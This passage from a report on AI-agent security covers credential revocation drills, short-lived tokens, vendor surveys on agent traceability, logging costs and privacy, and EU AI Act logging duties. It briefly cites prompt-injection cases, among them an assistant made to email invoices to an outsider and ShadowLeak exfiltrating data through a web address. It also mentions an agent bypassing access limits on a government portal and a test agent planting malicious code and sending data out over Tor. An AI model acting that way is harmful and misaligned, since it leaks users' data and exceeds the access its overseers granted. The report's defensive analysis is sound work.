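| Another agent | The assistant has passed part of its work, and a separate token, to a calendar agent | Find and revoke the tokens issued along the way, and stop those agents too |
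| Stored memory | The assistant has saved the injected instructions and may follow them when its access returns | Keep a copy for the investigation and block the memory until someone has reviewed it |

The deployer can do this only if its telemetry links each session, task and token to the request that created it. Without those links, the deployer has to shut down everything the assistant might have started.

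Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* summarises guidance by Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. They recommend acting on four layers at once: revoke credentials and suspend sessions, block outbound traffic, disable tools and freeze the agent's state, and restrict data access while increasing logging. This is a good defence against slow revocation, because if a deleted token still works for 18 minutes, a block on outbound traffic can keep the agent from sending anything out in the meantime.

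The best first step depends on who is using the credential. If injected text is steering the deployer's own agent, the deployer can stop the harness, which prevents further calls by the agent even if its token still works. Stopping the harness doesn't stop a thief who has copied the token and is using it from another computer, as in the Drift case. The deployer then depends on the service that accepts the token to stop accepting it. A customer of a hosted agent such as Deep Research also depends on the provider to stop the harness.

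Rittenhouse and Johnson also recommend circuit breakers, which automatically suspend an agent as soon as it crosses a set threshold. This removes the delay between alert and decision, but every false alarm then interrupts the agent. A deployer may therefore prefer to let the circuit breaker end only individual sessions and have a person decide whether to shut down the agent for everyone.

### A revocation drill

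A deployer can find out how long all this takes by revoking a credential of its own. Leon's method works for the last stage, and the drill can include the human steps as well:

1. Create a test credential of the same type as the real one, with permission only to read some harmless data.
2. Start sending a few requests a second with it from several regions, within the provider's rate limits, and record the time and result of each request.
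3. Tell the security team that the credential has leaked, and record when they decide to revoke it.
4. Let them follow the normal procedure, and record when they delete the credential.
5. Keep sending requests until none has succeeded for at least ten minutes.
6. Subtract the time of the decision from the time of the last accepted request.

A test that stops at the first refusal can underestimate how long revocation takes. In Leon's trials, some servers rejected the key within seconds while others accepted it for many minutes.

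Step 5 needs a long wait because successes become rare near the end. If one request in 1,000 still succeeds, a tester who sends four a second will see a success about once every four minutes. Ten minutes without a success is 2,400 refusals in a row, which is consistent with an acceptance rate of up to about 0.12%.

One drill is not enough, since Leon's windows varied by a factor of almost three. A deployer should repeat the drill and plan around the longest result, because an average would be too short for about half of its incidents.

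To test an agent, the deployer can also start a long session, schedule a harmless task and have the agent pass work to another agent before the revocation. Anything that still runs afterwards belongs on the list of things to stop. The deployer can also check that the provider's log is complete for the minutes after a deletion by comparing it with the script's record of accepted requests.

### Short-lived credentials

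A deployer can also use credentials that expire on their own, for example after 15 minutes. Each credential contains its expiry time, which every server can check against its own clock, so no deletion has to reach the servers. An agent that needs more time gets a new credential from a central issuer. To revoke the agent's access, the deployer tells the issuer to stop renewing the agent's credentials.

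Longest time-to-revoke ≈ time to block renewal + lifetime of the credential

If an administrator needs 5 minutes to block renewal, a 15-minute credential can work for up to 20 minutes after the decision to revoke it. That is only slightly better than the worst case for a standard Google key, and much worse than the newer Gemini keys. The main advantage of a short-lived credential is that it expires even if nobody notices the theft. If the half a million old keys that Truffle Security tested had been 15-minute credentials, they would have expired long before the test.

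Short-lived credentials lose their advantage if a thief can renew them. The Drift intruders also stole refresh tokens, so short-lived access tokens alone would not necessarily have stopped them. The deployer therefore has to keep whatever is needed to renew the credential where the agent and its other tools cannot read it, and the issuer has to check who is requesting the renewal.

Deleting an ordinary key after each task is a poor substitute when deletion is slow. Leon points out that if a service creates a Google API key for one job and then deletes it, the key may keep working for another 23 minutes. A key created for a two-minute job could therefore work for 25 minutes.

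In *This Key Will Self-Destruct*, Honea (2026) proposes an Open Revocable Key Standard under which every leaked credential would be revoked or being revoked within 60 seconds of its discovery. Google's service account keys already stop working that quickly once someone deletes them. The standard would not have shortened the twelve days before Salesloft detected the Drift thefts, because the 60 seconds start only when someone finds the leak.

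Short lifetimes also make every agent depend on the issuer. With 15-minute credentials, 1,000 agents running around the clock need 96,000 new ones a day, and if the issuer is down for more than 15 minutes, all of them lose access, some halfway through a task. One-hour credentials would cut that to 24,000 a day and leave more time to repair the issuer, but a stolen one would work for up to four times as long. Logs are also harder to follow with short lifetimes, because one agent may use 96 credentials in a day, and investigators can only link them if each entry records the agent's identifier.

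## Surveys of deployments: how many lack telemetry, and why

Estimates of how many organisations keep records linking an agent's actions to a user come from self-reported surveys and vary widely. In one survey from late 2025, 28% of respondents said they could reliably trace agents' actions in every environment. In another from January 2026, 69% agreed that they could trace them. A company that sells software for controlling agents paid for each survey.

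### Who asked whom

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that promotes good security practice, ran four of the surveys, each for a different company. The companies paid for the surveys and helped write the questions, and the Alliance's analysts interpreted the answers. *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) covers the survey for Strata, *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) covers the one for Aembit, and *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) covers the one for Zenity. The fourth survey was for Token Security (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026).

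Three security and software vendors ran their own surveys: Gravitee (2026), NeuralTrust in *The State of AI Agent Security 2026*, and Akto, whose results Vineet reports in *The State of Agentic AI Security 2025*. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) covers a survey that the analyst firm EMA conducted for the security company Cequence. Palmer's *AI Agent Adoption Creates Risk as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (2026) and Pogorelec's *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (2026) are news articles about the October 2026 survey by Splunk, Cisco's monitoring business. The market-research firm IDC gives two figures in a marketing post, *The Audit Trail That Doesn’t Exist* (2026).

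NeuralTrust prints its question in full. The other rows paraphrase the published results.

| Survey and sponsor | Respondents | Question or measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance for Strata, September–October 2025 | 285 IT and security professionals | Can reliably trace agents' actions to a human or system | 28% everywhere, 46% in some environments, 9% not at all, 16% unsure |
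| Same survey | Same | Monitoring in place | 45% session tracing, 43% context-aware audit logs, 19% none of these, 17% unsure |
| Cloud Security Alliance for Zenity, September and November 2025 | 445 IT and security professionals | Confidence in detecting threats specific to agents | 16% high, 44% low or none |
| Baron for Aembit, January 2026 | 228 IT and security professionals | Can trace an agent's actions to their context or initiator | 25% strongly agree, 44% somewhat agree |
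| Cloud Security Alliance for Token Security, January 2026 | 418 IT and security professionals | Confidence in visibility into agents; discovery of unknown agents in the past year | 68% high confidence; 82% found unknown agents |
| NeuralTrust, August–September 2025 | 164 security and data leaders | "Which agent security capabilities does your organization currently have in place?" | 42% activity monitoring |
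| Vineet for Akto, 2025 | More than 100 security and AI leaders | Monitors prompts, tool calls and outputs end to end | 38%; nearly 20% have no controls at all |
| Gravitee, 2026 | 750 technology executives | Agents that nobody actively monitors or secures | 47% of agents |
| SecureWorld on EMA for Cequence, August 2026 | 202 IT and security leaders | Cannot easily produce a full record of one agent's past 30 days | 46% |
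| Palmer on Splunk, October 2026 | 2,050 IT operations and engineering staff | Has no clearly defined owner for monitoring AI | 38% |
| IDC, 2026 | Not given | Lacks basic controls to contain agents; cannot shut down a rogue agent | 60%; 35% |

IDC's figures concern control over agents, not records of what the agents did. Nobody can compare them with the other results without knowing whom IDC surveyed and what it asked.

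### A 21% figure with an unclear origin

Articles on agent security often repeat that only 21% of companies can see what their agents are doing. OODA Loop's *Most enterprises can’t stop stage-three AI agent threats, VentureBeat survey finds* credits a 21% figure for "runtime visibility" to a Gravitee survey of 919 executives and practitioners. But Gravitee's press release gives a sample of 750 and does not contain the 21% figure.

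Akto's *The 2025 State of Agentic AI Security Report* (2025) also gives a figure of 21%, but for the share of organisations that keep a complete, up-to-date inventory of their agents and MCP connections. Digital Commerce 360 reported this as 21% with "complete visibility" across agents' behaviour, permissions, tool use or data access, and described Akto's "100+" respondents as "hundreds". Help Net Security's *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up* quotes a briefing by the AIUC-1 Consortium, which promotes a security standard for agents, that uses almost the same words for its own 21%.

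The Alliance's survey for Strata found that 21% of organisations keep a real-time register of agents. Gravitee also reports 21%, and may have surveyed a different group and reached the same figure by coincidence. A register lists which agents exist, and a company can keep a perfect one without recording any tool calls, so the 21% is poor evidence of how many companies monitor what their agents do.

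### Why the other figures differ

Much of the difference between 28% and 69% comes from the answer options each survey gave. In the Strata survey, 28% could trace actions everywhere and another 46% could do so in some environments, totaling 74% with at least partial tracing. In the Aembit survey, 25% strongly agreed that they could trace actions and 44% somewhat agreed, totaling 69%. In both surveys, then, about a quarter of respondents report full tracing and about seven in ten report at least some.

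Some samples also include companies that have no agents to monitor. In NeuralTrust's survey, 46% of respondents had not started adopting agents. If the 42% with activity monitoring were all among the other 54%, then 78% of those using or testing agents had it. NeuralTrust's summary gives figures of 65% for monitoring activity and 72% for having deployed or scaling agents, but neither matches the detailed results.

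Gravitee counts agents instead of companies. If nine companies each monitor their only agent and a tenth company monitors none of its 91, then 90% of companies monitor all their agents, but 91% of agents are unmonitored. Gravitee's estimate that more than 1.5 million agents are ungoverned is slightly higher than its other figures imply, since 47% of 3 million is 1.41 million.

Small samples add uncertainty. If Akto had 100 randomly chosen respondents, the 95% interval around its 38% would run from about 29% to 48%. None of the vendors describes a random sample, so the real uncertainty is larger. People who agree to answer questions about agent security may work for companies that take it unusually seriously or that have just had an incident.

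### Confident companies with unknown agents

In the Token Security survey, 68% of respondents had high confidence in their visibility into agents, yet 82% had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year. At least 50% of respondents must have reported both (68 + 82 − 100).

This need not be a contradiction, as the Alliance treats it. A company that doesn't look for unapproved agents won't find any, so finding them can be a sign of good monitoring. The press release's headline that 82% of enterprises "have unknown AI agents" also goes beyond the survey answers, because those companies had already discovered the agents they reported. Still, 41% of respondents had made such a discovery more than once, which suggests that new agents regularly appear without the security team's knowledge.

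Infrequent checks may explain part of the confidence. *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) reports that 59% of organisations in the same survey monitor agents periodically. A company that reviews its agents monthly can sincerely report good visibility and still miss an agent started the day after a review.

EMA's survey is better evidence of overconfidence because it compares what respondents believed with what they did. About 94% were confident that their agents had no more access than the agents needed, but only 33% limited agents' access to their task, so at least 61% were confident without that limit. Randolph Barr, Cequence's security chief, thinks such confidence mostly comes from having a policy and an approval process. Only 32% of respondents could automatically detect and contain an agent's out-of-scope action within minutes, while 55% needed hours and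 manual work.

### What surveys paid for by sellers can support

Companies that sell monitoring tools benefit when a survey finds that monitoring is inadequate. They can write questions that set a demanding standard, such as tracing in "all environments", and put the worst result in the headline. Agreement between several such surveys is weaker evidence than it seems, because the sponsors share this interest. Osterman Research's *Some thoughts on Salt Security's State of AI and API security report* (2026) notes that most of the research the firm sees and conducts finds a gap between the deployment of agents and their security.

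The respondents probably err in the opposite direction, because few managers like to admit that they cannot account for their own systems. An admission is therefore more informative than a claim of good visibility. The wording may have led some of the 46% to say that they cannot easily produce a 30-day record of an agent's activity, but it is unlikely to explain all of those answers.

The surveys are good evidence that incomplete telemetry is common, but they cannot establish whether 15% or 40% of companies have full tracing. They also did not measure how complete the logs were. A Microsoft customer affected by the Copilot fault, for example, could have truthfully reported that it logged Copilot's actions. A better survey would ask each company to run twenty known actions and count how many appear in its log.

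### Why the records are missing

#### Logs built for other purposes

About half of the respondents in Splunk's survey said their monitoring tools were not built for AI. Many of these tools are meant to help engineers find faults, as were the Salesforce logs that omitted the user and the agent. Darinor's *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026) argues that ordinary logs don't show an investigator what the model saw, why it chose a tool or whose authority it acted under.

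When agents use shared accounts or people's accounts, it is harder to tell from the logs who acted. In the Aembit survey, 43% of organisations ran agents under shared service accounts and 31% under a human user's identity (respondents could choose several answers). If an agent uses an employee's account, the log entries name the employee, however many fields the log has. Only 32% of respondents could very clearly distinguish agents' actions from people's.

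OpenTelemetry does not record tool arguments or message content by default, which leaves further gaps in the evidence. Many deployers probably never change these defaults, though the surveys do not measure this.

#### The cost of storage

Pogorelec reports that 57% of organisations in the Splunk survey spend more on monitoring than on the infrastructure they monitor, and that half had an unexpected telemetry bill this year. These figures cover all monitoring, not just AI, but such costs are a reason a manager might resist collecting prompts and tool results too.

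The cost of storing the text depends heavily on how a deployer stores it, because the harness resends the whole conversation with each model call. For example, the agent loop from the section on costs starts with 5,000 input tokens and adds 1,000 per call, at an assumed four bytes per token.

| Calls in the run | Saving the full input of every call | Saving each piece of text once |
|---|---|---|
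| 10 | 0.38 MB | 0.06 MB |
| 100 | 21.8 MB | 0.42 MB |

For the longer run, saving each piece once takes about a fiftieth of the space. The deployer also has to record which pieces went into each call, because the harness may shorten or reorder the conversation. Deployers can therefore reduce the storage they need, but those who log through an off-the-shelf tool may not be able to change how it stores text.

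#### Privacy duties

Prompts and tool results often contain personal data about staff, customers and strangers. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation may collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, and keep it only as long as that purpose requires. Security is a legitimate purpose, so the GDPR does not forbid agent logs, but a company has to justify what it records and restrict who can read it. In Germany, a works council also has a say in the introduction of technical systems that can monitor employees. Contracts can add limits, such as those that stop Salesforce's security staff from reading customers' prompts.

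A cautious legal department may refuse to approve any content logs. That reduces one privacy risk, but it can leave the company unable to notify people when an agent leaks their data.

#### Short retention and paid logs

Darinor writes that OpenAI keeps API data for 30 days by default, and not at all under its zero-retention terms. Some incidents take longer than 30 days to discover. Goli (2026), in *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer*, describes an OpenAI agent that got around access restrictions on an Australian government portal on 18 June 2026. Services Australia, the agency responsible, learned of it on 10 September, 84 days later. If a deployer relied on a 30-day copy and discovered an incident that late, the copy would have been deleted 54 days earlier.

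Short retention protects users' privacy, and many customers ask for it. The deployer can compensate by saving its own copy from the start, if it runs the harness or the provider offers an export.

Organisations can also lack logs because vendors charge extra for them. In June 2023, the US State Department discovered that intruders were reading its email. It was able to detect them because it paid for a more expensive Microsoft licence that included detailed records of access to messages, which cheaper licences did not. After public criticism, Microsoft made more of its logs available at no extra cost. Among AI products, OpenAI's enterprise service includes an export of conversations for compliance teams, so a small firm on a cheaper plan may have nothing to feed into its security tools.

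#### Tools that nobody approved

A company cannot keep a log for an agent it does not know about. Microsoft reports that 29% of employees have used unapproved agents for work, based on a survey it commissioned of more than 1,700 data security professionals. These respondents are not typical employees, so the figure is weak evidence about the whole workforce. In the Zenity survey, 54% of organisations reported between 1 and 100 unapproved agents.

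Personal accounts leave an even larger gap. According to the AIUC-1 briefing, 63% of employees who used AI tools in 2025 pasted sensitive company data into personal chatbot accounts. The provider keeps those conversations for the employee, and the employer has no right to export them. Strict rules on approved tools can widen this gap if they push staff towards their own accounts.

#### No responsible team

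In the Splunk survey, 38% of respondents said their organisation had not clearly defined who is responsible for monitoring AI. For 42%, the main obstacle was that another team was responsible for it. Pogorelec gives the example of an agent stuck in a loop, calling an internal service thousands of times a minute. Engineers see a performance problem, while the security team sees what looks like an attack.

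Baron found a similar spread of responsibility for agents' access. The security team was the main owner in 28% of organisations, developers in 21%, the IT department in 19% and the identity team in 9%, while 9% had no clear owner. This matters for telemetry because the defaults stay in place unless someone has the job of paying for storage, negotiating with the legal department and checking that the log is complete.

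The surveys measure how common these conditions are, but not how much each contributes to missing records. Assigning ownership is probably the best first step, because the team responsible can then deal with most of the other causes.

### The case against recording everything

A full log gathers secrets from many systems in one place. In Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026*, 36% of employees said they had shared personnel information with AI tools, 29% confidential company documents, and 16% login credentials or passwords. If a company with 1,000 employees like these logged every prompt, its log could contain the credentials of about 160 people. The intruders in the Drift case searched stolen support messages for credentials.

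Money may also do more good if it is spent on restricting agents' access, because restrictions can prevent a leak and logs cannot. Nancy Wang, chief technology officer of the password company 1Password, told Help Net Security that agents with tight, temporary permissions "simply cannot access what they were never granted". If Maria's assistant had been able to email only colleagues, the injected text could not have made it send the invoices directly to an outsider. In the Aembit survey, 74% agreed that agents often receive more access than they need.

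This is a good argument for restricting access first, but not for going without records. Many agents need dangerous permissions. For example, an assistant that answers suppliers has to email outsiders. Deployers also need records to decide which permissions to remove. If three months of complete logs contain no use of a tool, removing it is unlikely to disrupt much.

Monitoring can also catch problems that restrictions miss. Goli describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. Monitoring detected unusual data leaving the test system through the anonymity network Tor, and the team contained the incident within an hour.

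#### Recording less

A deployer can keep a log and still reduce its risks. The table applies four methods to the record of Maria's stolen invoices.

| Method | What the log would keep | What an investigator could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction before storage | The text, with labels in place of names, account numbers and passwords | Details that the redaction software removes by mistake |
| Metadata only | Time, user, tool, recipient's domain, attachment size and the sources of the preceding text | The wording of message 5, which contained the injected instructions |
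| Hashes of the content | A short value that identifies message 5 and the attachment | The content itself, if no other copy exists |
| Limited retention, for example 30 days for content and a year for metadata | Everything for 30 days, then the metadata | The wording, if someone discovers the theft later |

Like any other detector, redaction software misses some secrets, which stay in the log. It works best on data with a fixed format, such as card numbers, and less well on a password in the middle of a sentence.

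Metadata would be enough to raise suspicion here, because it shows an outside recipient and a message from an external sender in the input. It would be less useful against ShadowLeak, which put the stolen data in the web address, because a log that kept only the domain would omit that data.

Darinor recommends recording a hash of the model's full input with each step and storing the text separately. If the deployer has deleted its copy but the supplier's email is still in Maria's mailbox, an investigator can hash that email and check whether the assistant read exactly that text. This requires a separate hash for each message, since a single hash of the whole input matches only if every other part is also available. A plain hash gives little protection to short, predictable values such as phone numbers, because anyone who obtains the log can hash every possible number and look for a match,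 unless the deployer includes a secret key in the hash.

Goli, an engineer at Capital One, adds that an agent that summarises public documents needs much less telemetry than one that moves money or sends messages outside the company. A deployer could therefore keep full arguments for calls that send, change or delete something, and only metadata for most other calls. Reads of sensitive data would need more than metadata, because an investigator has to know which records the agent saw.

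### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires logs only for systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products, and systems for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring, exam grading and parts of policing.

Under the Act, the provider of a system is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name. If a software company builds a recruitment agent on OpenAI's model and sells it, the company is the agent's provider and the employer who uses it is the deployer.

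| Article | Whom it binds | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Providers, when they design the system | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, including events that help people identify risks and monitor its operation |
| 19 | Providers | Keep the automatic logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployers | Monitor the system in use, and keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months |

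Other EU or national law, especially on data protection, can change the six-month minimum. Financial institutions keep these logs as part of the records that financial law requires.

The duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them in July (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The high-risk rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in regulated products (Lewis Silkin, *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light*, 2026). The new timetable covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*), which contain all three articles.

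Even then, a log that satisfies the Act could be of little use after an injection. Article 12 describes the purposes logged events should serve, but it sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. It does not specifically require logs to include tool arguments or the origin of text in the model's input. Deployers have to keep only the logs "under their control", so if only the provider of a hosted agent holds its log, the provider's own duty becomes the important one.

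Location alone does not exempt a provider. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces Article 2, under which the Act covers providers that place systems on the EU market wherever they are established. Several kinds of deployment nevertheless fall outside the logging duties:

- Most office assistants, coding agents and customer-service chatbots are not high-risk in ordinary use. This includes the usual uses of Copilot, Deep Research, Claude Code and Agentforce.
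- Some systems in an Annex III field are exempt because they do only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and pose no significant risk. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people.
- Most of the high-risk rules no longer apply directly to AI in machinery, which now comes under the EU's machinery law, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.
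- The Act does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, systems built solely for scientific research, or people who use AI for purely personal purposes.
- The Act generally spares high-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities get only a longer deadline.

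A deployment can become high-risk when its use changes. If Maria's company started using its mailbox assistant to rank job applicants, the assistant would probably become high-risk. Because the company changed the system's purpose, it could then count as the provider as well as the deployer, and would have to meet the duties in all three articles.
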